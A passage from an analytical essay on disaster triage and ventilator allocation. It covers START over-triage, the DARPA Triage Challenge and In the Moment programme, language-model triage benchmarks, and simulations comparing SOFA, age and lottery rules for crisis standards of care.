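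This doesn't prove that over-triage caused the deaths. Beirut had few medical facilities that the Marines could use, so the military had to evacuate everyone over long distances. Six of the seven who died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Distance could explain both the over-triage and the deaths. Some of the other rates rest on very small numbers, such as one death among four critically injured people after the bombing of the Old Bailey in London. Frykberg also cites a computer simulation of a hospital in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

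A simple calculation suggests that over-triage delays critical patients when red tags outnumber ambulance places. Suppose 12 people are critically injured and the first ambulances have 15 places. If only those 12 have red tags, they all leave on the first trip. If 12 others also have red tags, over-triage is 50%, and if the crew picks among the reds at random, an average of 7.5 of the 12 leave on the first trip. At 80% over-triage there are 60 red tags, and the average falls to 3. With 60 places, over-triage would not delay anyone's journey, though the hospital might still struggle. A triage officer needs to know the number of places to judge how much over-triage is acceptable, but neither START's colours nor the usual accuracy figures include it.

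### Why crews still use simple charts

START's main advantage is that almost anyone can learn it. Wisnesky and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 400 people with no professional training sorted casualties on paper. Those given last-minute START training got 94.2% of cases right, compared with 59.8% for the others. By the trial's count, wrong tags would have led to 91 preventable deaths in the trained group and 458 among 6,000 cases in the untrained group. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* found that first responders using START tagged 83.6% correctly in full-scale drills with 1,090 simulated casualties. ASPR TRACIE's *Trauma Care and Triage*, a collection from the US health department, suggests that experienced staff triage best with their own clinical skill, and that START and SALT are most useful to people who rarely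 triage. It adds that triage shouldn't delay transport when there are enough vehicles.

START is also faster. In one of the Sacco simulations, each assessment took about 30 seconds with START and 45 seconds with the Sacco method. One responder assessing 60 casualties would therefore need 30 minutes instead of 45. The first crew to arrive may not know how many people are injured or how many ambulances will come, and START works without that information. Because START doesn't use those numbers, a casualty's tag doesn't get worse when more injured people are found nearby, which some people will see as a form of fairness.

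The Sacco method needs a forecast of how quickly untreated people get worse, and good data on this are scarce. The 11 specialists estimated the rate using the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. Navin and colleagues say this technique is meant for cases where evidence is missing or insufficient. *Using the Model of Resource and Time-Based Triage (MORTT)* adds that the survival figures don't come from mass-casualty incidents and that the data behind the model remain unpublished.

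A wrong forecast can make the calculation recommend the worse order. Suppose that in the six-person example the two people in between would really have a 0.70 chance of living after an hour's wait, not 0.40. Largest-gain-first, using the wrong figure, still treats both of them now and saves 3.86 people on average, while treating the worst hurt first would save 3.96. The two orders are equally good when the true chance is 0.60, so the calculation gives the right answer here unless the experts' estimate is more than 0.20 too low. That margin gives some protection, but nobody knows how far off the experts are.

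Some simpler methods take numbers into account without a computer. Navin and colleagues also wrote printed rules for soldiers without software, and in the simulations these saved as many people as the full calculation, or nearly as many. Crews still have to work out scores, though. *ReSTART* (Mills, Argon and colleagues, 2014) keeps START's colours and changes only the order of transport. As vehicles become scarcer, it gives more priority to yellow patients, while START keeps putting red ones first. *ReSTART* doesn't rank patients within each colour, but crews need to do little more than count casualties and vehicles.

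To find out whether a protocol takes numbers into account, a trainer can repeat a drill with the same casualties and 4 ambulances instead of 16. Under START, the tags and the order of the colours will stay the same. Under SALT, some red tags should turn grey, and if none do, the responders are probably not using the question about resources. A trainer should also record when each person leaves, because accuracy figures compare tags with a reference and ignore the order of departure. A program that learns only to copy the tags would ignore it too. In the six-person example, a crew could tag everyone correctly and still save 3.28 people on average instead of 3.86.

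## Automating triage decisions

Triage software can take over three jobs from a crew: sensing who is hurt and how badly, predicting who will get worse, and deciding who goes first. Most published measurements cover the first two. The largest research programme on the third has measured how closely the software's decisions resemble those of a chosen person, not how many people survive.

### Finding and assessing the injured

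The biggest public test of automated sensing is the Triage Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, held in three rounds between 2024 and 2026. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes separate contests for robots and for prediction software, plus a virtual contest in the first year. In the robot contest, teams sent drones and ground vehicles into a staged disaster to find volunteers and mannequins representing the injured and assess them from a distance. The second round simulated an aircraft crash and a night ambush, with smoke and darkness to confuse the sensors (DARPA, 2025).

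The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team that came third in 2024 and second in 2025, won the $1.5 million first prize. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the team combined custom-built drones with three Spot robot dogs. The scenario was a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings and basements, and others wandered around asking for help.

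In the deciding stage, medics worked alongside the machines. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights behind the score.

| Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| 20% | Share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they "die" |
| 25% | How quickly and accurately machines locate casualties |
| 25% | How quickly and accurately machines make a first assessment |
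| 15% | Accuracy of evacuation priorities |
| 15% | Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

The scoring item closest to lives saved is the share of severely injured people treated in time. If the maximum score is 100 and 20 people are severely injured, each extra person the medics reach in time adds one point. Teams also earn 15 bonus points if their machines run autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, as much as they would earn for reaching 15 of those 20 people in time. The bonus makes sense in a contest meant to find out what autonomous machines can do, but the winning team isn't necessarily the one that would save the most people.

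The treatment item is also scored as a percentage, so treating 5 people out of 10 counts the same as treating 50 out of 100. This does no harm when every team faces the same course, but a rescue service that used the percentage to choose between two disasters would ignore how many people each one affected.

Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, examine how well their team's robots did in the 2024 round. The team, Chiron, came fourth out of eleven. Its separate programs for detecting bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness often returned nothing because a sensor had failed or something blocked the view. The team connected these programs through a Bayesian network, which links conditions by probabilities and updates all of them when it receives evidence about one. Three emergency medicine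 experts helped set the probabilities because there was no suitable data to learn them from. If a camera detects an amputated leg, for example, the network raises its estimate that the person is bleeding severely, even if no program has detected blood.

The researchers tested the system on 20 casualties, with nine things to assess about each. (They left out a third scenario because of a hardware failure.)

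| Assessments, out of 180 | Robot alone | Robot with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 55 | 171 |
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |

With the network, the share of all assessments that the robot got right rose from 14% to 53%, mostly because it attempted more of them. Accuracy among the attempts rose only from 46% to 56%, and the number of wrong answers more than doubled. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how medics respond when the robot gives no answer. A medic without an answer will know to check the casualty, while a wrong "no severe bleeding" may send the medic elsewhere. With the network, the robot judged severe bleeding correctly in 12 of 19 attempts and breathing trouble in 16 of 19, but these totals don't separate missed cases from false alarms.

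Sensing errors can also make a system miscount people. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that responders may help only the people the system can detect and neglect needs that are hard to measure. Suppose five people are trapped in a cellar and a drone detects one of them, while two others lie in the open. A dispatch program that adds up lives correctly will still send the team to the two, because its count for the cellar is wrong. A better program would allow for missed detections. If drones find only one in five people in cellars, one detection suggests that about five are there. The first stage of the DARPA final gave teams a reason to be cautious about uncertain detections, because each false alarm lowered their score.

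### Predicting who will get worse

In the Triage Challenge's data contest, teams tried to predict which trauma patients would need a life-saving intervention. To win a prize in 2025, according to DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*, a team had to beat a baseline program and meet thresholds for sensitivity (the share of patients needing help that the program flags), specificity (the share of other patients it doesn't flag) and how early the prediction came. MSAI's winning program scored 25.87 with detailed health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, so it did almost as well with only the sort of data a crew might collect in the field.

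That result may not carry over to other predictions. Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, used hospital data to predict which emergency patients would go to intensive care or die. They found a gap between predictions from full hospital records and predictions from the more limited information available at a disaster scene.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital tools in triage. They pooled four studies of how well models identified adults in emergency departments who would become critically ill or deteriorate. The pooled figure was 0.874 on the scale used to compare START and Sacco, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four studies that compared an AI model directly with another approach, the AI did better by 0.065 to 0.120. Results varied widely between studies, and the reviewers expect a figure from 0.80 to 0.92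 in a new setting.

Ashour and El-Banna also projected that, for every 10,000 emergency visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Pairing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other gives three to four extra false alarms for each additional critical case caught. These projections depend on assumed rates of illness and assumed cut-offs, and the reviewers caution that distinguishing well between patients doesn't establish better outcomes.

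As with over-triage after a bombing, those extra false alarms matter little when there is a free bed for everyone but a good deal when there isn't. A risk model gives a patient the same score in both situations because it scores one patient at a time.

A severity score also doesn't estimate how much treatment would help. In the following invented case, a surgical team has four hours, after which all five patients will be beyond help.

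| Patient | Chance of living without surgery | Chance of living with surgery | Hours of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4 |
| B, C, D and E, each | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |

A severity score puts A first, because A is the most likely to die. Operating on A saves 2.3 people on average, counting those who survive without surgery, while operating on the other four saves 3.7. A score based on benefit would put the other four first, since surgery raises A's chance of survival by 0.20 and each of the others' by 0.40. But suppose surgery raised A's chance to 0.60, a gain of 0.50, the largest of the five. Ranking by individual benefit would then put A first and save 2.6 people on average, while operating on the other four would still save 3.7. To find the better choice, a program needs data on how long each operation takes and how many hours the team has. With a second surgical team, everyone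 could have an operation and the order wouldn't matter.

Training a program on past records can also produce wrong estimates of benefit. If prompt surgery nearly always saves people with a certain injury, the records will show them as survivors, and a model trained to predict death may rate them as low risk. Predicting transfer to intensive care has another problem, because staff can transfer a patient only when there is a bed. A model trained on those transfers may partly learn how full the unit used to be, without any information about how full it is today.

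### Language models that see one patient at a time

Large language models can read a description of a casualty and choose a triage tag. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the START protocol, using 54 cases written by experts and 2,000 generated by another language model. Software checked that each generated case had the right tag under START's rules, and three doctors could not tell the generated cases from the experts'.

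| Model | Correct on expert-written cases | Correct on generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |

In an incident with 54 casualties, 92% accuracy means about four wrong tags and 66% means about 18. Hagiwara and colleagues treat the generated cases as a good stand-in for the others because the two sets of results correlate at 0.92. But the correlation drops to about 0.55 without Mistral 7B, which did badly on both. All six models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are a better guide to the test than to what current models can do.

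The test's instructions describe a bombing at a football stadium and direct the model to triage all the patients, but then present only one. They define the lowest category as people unlikely to survive given their injuries, "level of available care, or both", but don't specify what care is available. A model could score 100% without knowing whether there were ten casualties or a thousand. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that casualties in a real incident are interconnected and that tagging is only part of the job.

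Tests in ordinary emergency departments also assess patients one at a time. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven language models' ratings with the urgency levels that 25 physicians at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, had given to 39,375 patients. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest raw agreement, at 61.7%. Agreement with a physician doesn't measure survival, and a model that disagreed might sometimes have been right.

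*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models aren't ready to triage patients on their own, because nothing in their training or in the usual tests makes them represent how much worse some errors are than others. In a disaster, the harm from an error also depends on capacity, so a mistaken red tag does more damage when ambulances are full. One could test a model by giving it a list of casualties and a number of ambulance places, asking for an order of departure, and comparing the expected number of survivors with the number under the best possible order. Changing only the number of places would show whether the model takes capacity into account.

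### In the Moment

DARPA took on the decision itself in a separate programme called In the Moment. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asks for software that can make difficult triage decisions without a human approving each one. Developers usually test AI against known right answers, but DARPA argues that there is no right answer to test against when trusted medics disagree about whom to treat, as they often do. It proposes to base trust on how closely the software resembles those medics instead. Turek, who managed the programme, defines trust in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024) as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm, and contrasts this with the usual focus on error rates.

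The call lays out the method in steps.

1. A few trusted experts, perhaps three to five, answer questions about triage scenarios. Most of the questions offer a fixed set of choices.
2. Researchers use the answers to place each expert on scales such as willingness to take risks.
3. The software answers the same questions and gets a place on the same scales.
4. An alignment score, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a close match, compares the software with the experts.

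DARPA gives two examples of what this might lead to. Soldiers with little medical training could carry software that decides as a group of experienced medics would. The head of a combat hospital could have software tuned to decide as they would, and would probably be responsible for its decisions.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) published an early set of 62 scenarios for the programme. Cognitive scientists wrote them to bring out six attributes, and labelled each answer as high or low on one of them. The attributes included a preference for following protocol, fairness, a tendency to keep treating current patients rather than switch to new ones, and moral desert, which meant favouring patients who had behaved well.

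The remaining two attributes concern how many people are saved. Hu and colleagues define a person high in utilitarianism as someone who will try to save the most people, even if this means withholding care from patients it is unlikely to help. This attribute had 21 scenarios, more than any other. A person high in risk aversion may accept a lower expected total to avoid widely varying outcomes, for example by saving 100 people for certain instead of taking a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

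To tune a language model, Hu and colleagues gave it instructions that described an attribute at a high or low level. For each scenario, they collected five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones. If the goal was high fairness, each "high" answer added a point to the option it chose, and each "low" answer subtracted one. If the "high" answers split three to two for option A and the "low" answers split four to one for it, A scores −1 and B scores +1, so the program chooses B even though seven of the ten answers favoured A. The best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the intended label 83% of the time for high settings and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% for each before tuning. Utilitarianism and risk aversion, the two attributes that matter most for how many people survive, were among the harder ones to tune. These models were small by today's standards, and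 newer ones might be easier to tune.

Kitware, a software company that worked on the programme, later changed the method. According to its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model no longer picks an option but uses a few examples to rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation then chooses the option whose ratings are closest to those of the human decision-maker.

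*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the evaluation team's results. By then the list of attributes had narrowed to four, which did not include utilitarianism.

| Attribute | What it measures | Does it concern numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Giving priority according to patients' responsibility for what happened | No |
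| Affiliation focus | Giving priority to members of one's own unit | No |
| Personal safety | Protecting oneself when there is danger during triage | No |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found | Indirectly |

"Search or stay" comes closest to addressing the number of lives at stake, since a medic who searches may find more people to help. But a medic could be willing to search without caring whether there are two people over the hill or twenty.

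McVay and colleagues analysed data from 64 military medical personnel, probably mostly combat medics, since medics made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. Participants answered questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw the decisions of an AI tuned to resemble them, a baseline AI and an AI tuned to differ from them, and rated their trust in each. Participants tended to trust an AI more when it resembled them more closely, but resemblance accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings (correlations of 0.22 and 0.23).

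The result was much clearer when participants had to say which AI they would hand decisions over to. They chose the one that resembled them over the baseline in 85% of cases. According to Kitware, that was the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60% in the first. The team also found that the questionnaire predicted how people behaved in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated, so the attributes seem to capture something real about how medics act. The reported results don't include how many patients would have lived under any of the decision-makers.

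The 2022 call planned a first phase on triage by small units in the field and a second on mass-casualty triage, which might have drawn more attention to the number of lives at stake. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber security, where the trade-offs are between keeping data confidential, accurate and available. The mass-casualty phase doesn't appear to have gone ahead as planned, although "search or stay" does refer to mass-casualty incidents.

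### Copying someone who gives numbers little weight

A hospital commander might treat group size as one consideration among many and often send the only ambulance to one person instead of five. Software that always made the same decisions as the commander could get a perfect alignment score, and judging by the evidence from In the Moment, the commander would probably prefer it to an untuned program. Neither the score nor the preference would show how many people die under the policy.

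A program can give the number of lives even less weight than the person it copies does. Suppose the commander chooses the larger group 40% of the time, and the developers turn this into a target of 0.4, where 1 means choosing the larger group and 0 the smaller. A program that picks the option closest to the target will choose the smaller group every time, because 0.4 is nearer to 0 than to 1. With five people against one, the commander saves 2.6 on average and the program saves 1. With a target of 0.6, the program always saves five, while the commander saves 3.4 on average. A program that chose at random, with the same frequencies as the commander, would copy this behaviour more faithfully, but it would also lose as many lives on average.

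The method can also carry over human reasons that make no sense for a program. Parfit's excuse for someone who saves a person they love doesn't extend to a dispatch program. Yet "affiliation focus" builds a medic's loyalty to their own unit into software that belongs to no unit. Some armies may want that as policy. If so, they could write it down as a rule that others can read and challenge, instead of inferring it from one officer's answers.

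There is still a reasonable case for copying people's decisions. If commanders have to answer for what the software does, it seems unfair to give them software whose decisions they would reject. An officer who sends help to the smaller group may know something that the scenario leaves out, such as that a second ambulance is on its way. DARPA is right that experts disagree about many triage decisions, but researchers can estimate how many people would live under each option, as the Sacco method does, and report that figure beside the alignment score.

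They can also directly measure how the number of casualties affects the commander's choices. They could ask the commander to choose between helping one casualty and helping two, five, twenty or fifty equally injured casualties, and record when the answer changes. A commander who would help two people over one needs no special treatment. If the commander switches only at twenty, or never, whoever approves the software should know that before every medic starts using it.

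## Allocating ventilators and intensive care beds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Italy, India and other countries ran short of ventilators. Each patient needs one ventilator, so, as with livers, no allocation rule changes how many people a hospital can treat at once. A rule can still lead to more deaths if it gives ventilators to patients who die anyway while others who would have recovered go without. It can also lead to more deaths over several weeks, because one patient may need a ventilator for as long as several others would have needed it to recover.

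### Crisis standards and the SOFA score

Hospitals ration ventilators under crisis standards of care, which are plans for shortages so severe that staff have to make decisions that put patients at risk. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, such shortages arose in most jurisdictions during the pandemic. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 US states, and it varied widely.

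Most of these plans use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score from 0 to 24. A patient gets up to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, circulation, nervous system, blood, liver and kidneys), and a higher score means worse organ failure. Like the scores that crews use at a bombing, it measures one patient's condition and doesn't depend on how many others are waiting.

The main rules use the score in different ways. The table gives the versions that researchers have simulated.

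| Rule | How it ranks patients |
|---|---|
| Lottery | Everyone has the same chance |
| First come, first served | Earliest arrival first |
| Pure SOFA | Lowest score first |
| New York (2015) | Scores up to 7, then 8 to 11, then 12 or more |
| Maryland (2021) | Points for the SOFA band, plus 3 for an illness likely to kill within a year |
| Colorado (2020) | Points for the SOFA band, plus points for other illnesses and age |
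| Age bands | Youngest ten-year band first |

In the New York, Maryland, Colorado and age-band versions, a lottery settles ties. *Lottery or Triage?* describes an influential 2020 medical article that recommended a lottery for patients with similar prospects and advised against first come, first served, which ignores who is likely to survive and favours people who can get to a hospital quickly.

The protocol a hospital uses can determine who lives. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American protocols to nine hypothetical patients in a hospital with three available ventilators. A 92-year-old with dementia and a SOFA score of 4 received a ventilator under three of the protocols. A 45-year-old nurse with a score of 14 received one only under California's, because of her job. Sohmer and colleagues write that no two protocols gave the same result, but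 their table shows that the same three patients received ventilators under Pennsylvania's and Florida's.

### What each rule saves

Nobody can ethically test these rules by withholding ventilators, so the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take the records of patients who all received a ventilator, apply a rule, and count how many survivors would not have received one.

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison. It uses data from 3,707 admissions to the University of Rochester's hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021, including patients with and without COVID-19. The hospitals had built a system that copied clinical data from their electronic records every 30 minutes to support allocation decisions if ventilators ran out. About 73% of the patients survived to leave hospital.

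The program drew twenty patients at random, put them into ten pairs, and used the rule to choose which patient in each pair got the one available bed. It repeated this until it had dealt with every patient, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times. The simulation counted anyone without a bed as dead.

| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients | Extra lives compared with a lottery | Extra years of life compared with a lottery |
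|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | – | – |
| Maryland | 371 | 8.5 | 423 |
| New York | 376 | 13.1 | 409 |
| Pure SOFA | 380 | 16.6 | 842 |
| Colorado | 389 | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| Age bands | 392 | 29.1 | 3,419 |

(The journal first printed the wrong graphs with this study. A *Correction* (2024) replaced them and left these figures as they were.)

The two rules that consider age save the most lives and the most years of life, since younger patients survive more often and have longer to live. A designer choosing among these rules therefore doesn't have to choose between saving more lives and saving more years of life. But using age to refuse treatment may be illegal discrimination, and Herington and colleagues describe the legal status of such rules as uncertain.

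### Why the differences are small

With enough ventilators, 726 of every thousand patients would have lived. Under a lottery, 363 of them would have died because of the shortage, and the best rule would have saved only 29 of those 363.

Even a rule that knew exactly who would survive could not recover many more. If *p* is the chance that a patient survives with a ventilator, a lottery saves *p* people per pair on average. A perfect rule saves someone in every pair unless both patients would die anyway, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)². The difference is

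1 − (1 − *p*)² − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.726, this is about 0.20 lives per pair, or 100 per thousand patients. Age bands achieve 29% of that, and New York's rule achieves 13%.

New York's rule achieves so little because nearly everyone is in the same band.

| SOFA score | Share of patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 86% | 76% |
| 8 to 11 | 10% | 56% |
| 12 or more | 4% | 48% |

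Two patients drawn at random will be in the same band about 75% of the time, and the rule then becomes a lottery. In the remaining pairs, it picks the patient with better prospects, who is on average about 22 percentage points more likely to survive. A lottery would have picked that patient half the time anyway, so the gain is 11 points. Over 500 pairs, that comes to

500 × 0.247 × 0.109 ≈ 13 lives

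which matches the simulation. Age separates patients better. Survival falls from 93% among those under 25 to 50% among those over 85, and only about 18% of pairs fall in the same age band.

Herington and colleagues suggest that New York's and Maryland's rules do poorly because they have so few bands. Maryland's points for other illnesses may also have lowered the priority of some patients who would have lived. In the same data, patients with a higher score for other illnesses were slightly more likely to survive to discharge, after adjusting for age and SOFA.

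It can still make sense to keep bands wide because a difference of one SOFA point may be due to a missing test, and doctors may not want that to decide who lives. But like the tolerance band in the surgical example, a wide band discards real differences as well as errors.

The choice of rule matters most when there is about one bed for every two patients. With nine beds for ten patients, both people get a bed in eight of the simulation's ten pairs, so the rule affects only the other two, and age bands save about 5 more lives per thousand than a lottery. With one bed for ten patients, neither person gets a bed in eight of the pairs, and the rule again affects only two.

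Part of this pattern comes from comparing patients in pairs. If a hospital could rank all thousand patients on a single list by the same age bands, it would save more lives. With Rochester's survival rates, it would save about 42 more than a lottery if there were one bed for every two patients, and about 18 more if there were nine beds for every ten. The gain would still be largest at middle levels of scarcity, but it would be bigger at every level. A real hospital would probably do worse than the single list, because it can't rank people who haven't arrived yet.

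### Race and the choice of rule

In Rochester, the average age was 56 for Black patients, 53 for Hispanic patients and 64 for White patients, so rules that favour the young gave Black and Hispanic patients more of the beds. The table shows the extra lives saved per thousand patients in each group, compared with a lottery, when there was one bed for every two patients.

| Rule | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
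|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure SOFA | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

New York's rule comes closest to helping each group equally, but mainly by helping Black and Hispanic patients less. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down". Most of the patients were White, so the rates alone exaggerate the contrast. Among all 3,707 admissions, using New York's rule instead of age bands would mean about 70 fewer Black and Hispanic survivors and about 25 more White survivors.

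*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) found a disparity in the other direction at six Boston-area hospitals. The study examined 498 intensive care patients whom staff had scored in case rationing became necessary, which it never did. The Massachusetts score, which combined SOFA with other illnesses or life expectancy, put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

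The two studies used different scores on different patients, so they don't contradict each other. Rochester has two large hospital systems, and Herington and colleagues suspect that Black and Hispanic patients in poorer social circumstances may have been more likely to go to the other one. A hospital network can't assume a rule will affect its patients as it affected another network's, so it would need to run the comparison on its own records.

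### Simulations that disagree

Riviello and colleagues also compared their score with a lottery, using the 244 patients who had received ventilators. When 140 of them had to go without, the score led to 76 extra deaths and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. When only 30 had to go without, the figures were 8 and 23. (These lottery figures don't quite fit together. If 140 refusals cost 88 lives, then 30 should cost about 19.)

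Even with 19, the score saves about 45 lives per thousand patients in a mild shortage, compared with 5 for Rochester's best rule. Some of the gap arises because Riviello and colleagues ranked everyone together instead of in pairs. Their lowest priority group also seems to have included many patients who would have died even with treatment. But a sample of 244 is small, and the score relied on doctors' judgments of life expectancy, which may be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

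New York's rule may even do harm, according to *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). The study simulated a 15-day crisis in spring 2020 using 674 patients at a New York hospital system. The rule denied about 164 of them a ventilator, almost always by withdrawing it after a trial period. With continued treatment, 44.4% of those patients would have survived, compared with 34.8% of the patients who received the machines instead. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a rule meant to save the most lives should lead to clearly higher survival among the patients who receive the machines.

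Broad bands were again part of the problem, because the rule chose at random among everyone in the lowest band, including patients who were very likely to recover. When Walsh and colleagues split that band into three by current SOFA score, the share of denied patients who would have survived fell to 25.3%.

Hospitals usually count a missing part of the SOFA score as normal, which can make a patient look healthier than they are. In the same simulation, 31% of patients in the top band lacked at least three of the six parts, and only 20% of these patients survived, about half the rate for the band as a whole. Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Bias of Missing Data in Crisis Standards of Care*, found that missing data was more common during the crisis itself. Software that counts missing values as normal is therefore likely to make its worst mistakes when ventilators are scarcest.

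Many simulations treat all patients as if they had arrived at once. *The Importance of Incorporating Patient Throughput in Crisis Standards of Care Simulations* (Walsh and Pradhan, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Maryland's rule would have given 44 COVID-19 patients a worse score because of other illnesses, but only 17 of them were on a ventilator during the simulated two-week crisis.

*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more realistic comparison, using a program that follows 2,365 ventilated patients day by day under eight rules, including a lottery and first come, first served. The program simulates each rule 10,000 times and reassigns ventilators every morning. The paper covers only the method and leaves the survival results to a separate paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

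In March 2026 the Society of Critical Care Medicine published *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026). The panel made no recommendation for or against using a formal triage tool when beds run short, because it found too little evidence.

### One patient for twenty days or four for five

Herington and colleagues count one bed per patient, however long the patient stays. In a real shortage, the length of treatment determines how many people a ventilator can help.

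Suppose one ventilator is free on day 1, and patients A and B both need it. A will need it for 20 days and B for 5. Three more patients, C, D and E, will fall ill on days 6, 11 and 16 and will need it for 5 days each. Every patient has a 70% chance of surviving with the ventilator and will die without it.

| Who gets the ventilator on day 1 | Patients treated in 20 days | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
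| A | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 2.80 |
| A or B, by lottery | 1 or 4 | 1.75 |

If A and B have the same SOFA score, every SOFA rule in the first table ties them on day 1, and breaking the tie by lottery loses about one life on average. If A's chance of survival is slightly better, say 80%, a rule that ranks patients by chance of survival will always choose A and save 0.8 people on average instead of 2.8.

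The example is plausible. Zhu and colleagues report that patients in the New York crisis spent an average of 19.8 days on a ventilator. A quarter needed it for 5 days or less, and another quarter for 25 days or more.

A simple correction is to divide each patient's chance of survival by the expected number of days. A then scores 0.80 ÷ 20 = 0.04 lives per day and B scores 0.70 ÷ 5 = 0.14, so B goes first. The rule needs the chance of survival as well as the length of stay, because favouring short stays alone would also send ventilators to patients whose stays are short because they die quickly.

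Dividing by days makes sense only while other patients are waiting for the machine. If a second ventilator becomes free on day 6, patients C, D and E can use it in turn, so choosing A on day 1 leads to no more deaths than choosing B. The program therefore needs a forecast of how many patients will arrive and how long the shortage will last, neither of which is in a patient's record.

A person who refuses to add up claims could still accept this rule. On day 1 the choice is between A and B, whose claims are equal, and nobody can yet name C, D or E. If none of the five knew which patient they would be, each would have a 56% chance of living if B went first, 35% under the lottery and 14% if A went first. Once A is in the ward, though, A can object that a tie between two sick people was settled by counting people who aren't yet ill.

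A rule that favours short stays can also be unfair. In the Boston hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied, Black patients spent a median of 15 days on a ventilator, compared with 8 for White patients. Patients from socially vulnerable areas spent a median of 15 days, compared with 9 for others. Such a rule would have pushed both groups down the list, even if they were as likely to survive as everyone else.

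*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a triage rule that takes time into account and is simple enough for staff to follow as a short flow chart. The researchers used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients in the Bronx and a program that searched for the decisions with the lowest total penalty. A death carried a penalty of 100 and a survival a penalty of 1, and each further stage on the ventilator raised the penalty by 10%. In simulation, the rule led to up to 25% fewer excess deaths than New York's rule or first come, first served.

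However, the penalty for time is the same whether three patients are waiting or three hundred. Grand-Clément and colleagues chose this because tracking every patient together would have made the calculation too large. A tester can check any ventilator system for the same gap by giving two test patients the same score, setting their expected stays at 5 and 20 days, and then raising the number of new patients expected each day. If their order of priority never changes, the system is ignoring how many people the machine could help.

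### What happens to patients who are refused

Every patient in these records received a ventilator, so the records can't show how many would have lived without one. Most of the simulations assume that everyone refused a ventilator dies.

If a fixed share of the refused patients who would have survived on a ventilator also survive without one, the gap in lives saved between allocation rules shrinks by that share. At 30%, for example, age bands would save about 20 more lives per thousand than a lottery, instead of 29. Walsh and colleagues' 2026 program includes a test in which 70% or 90% of these patients die. Grand-Clément and colleagues' clinical partners thought a death rate of 90% to 95% was realistic, which would hardly change the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) trained a program to allocate ventilators and found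 that it kept its advantage over a lottery, youngest first and SOFA when fewer refused patients died.

The assumption matters more if some patients can manage without a ventilator much better than others. Here are two invented patients and one machine.

| Patient | Chance of living with the ventilator | Chance of living without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sicker | 0.70 | 0.10 |

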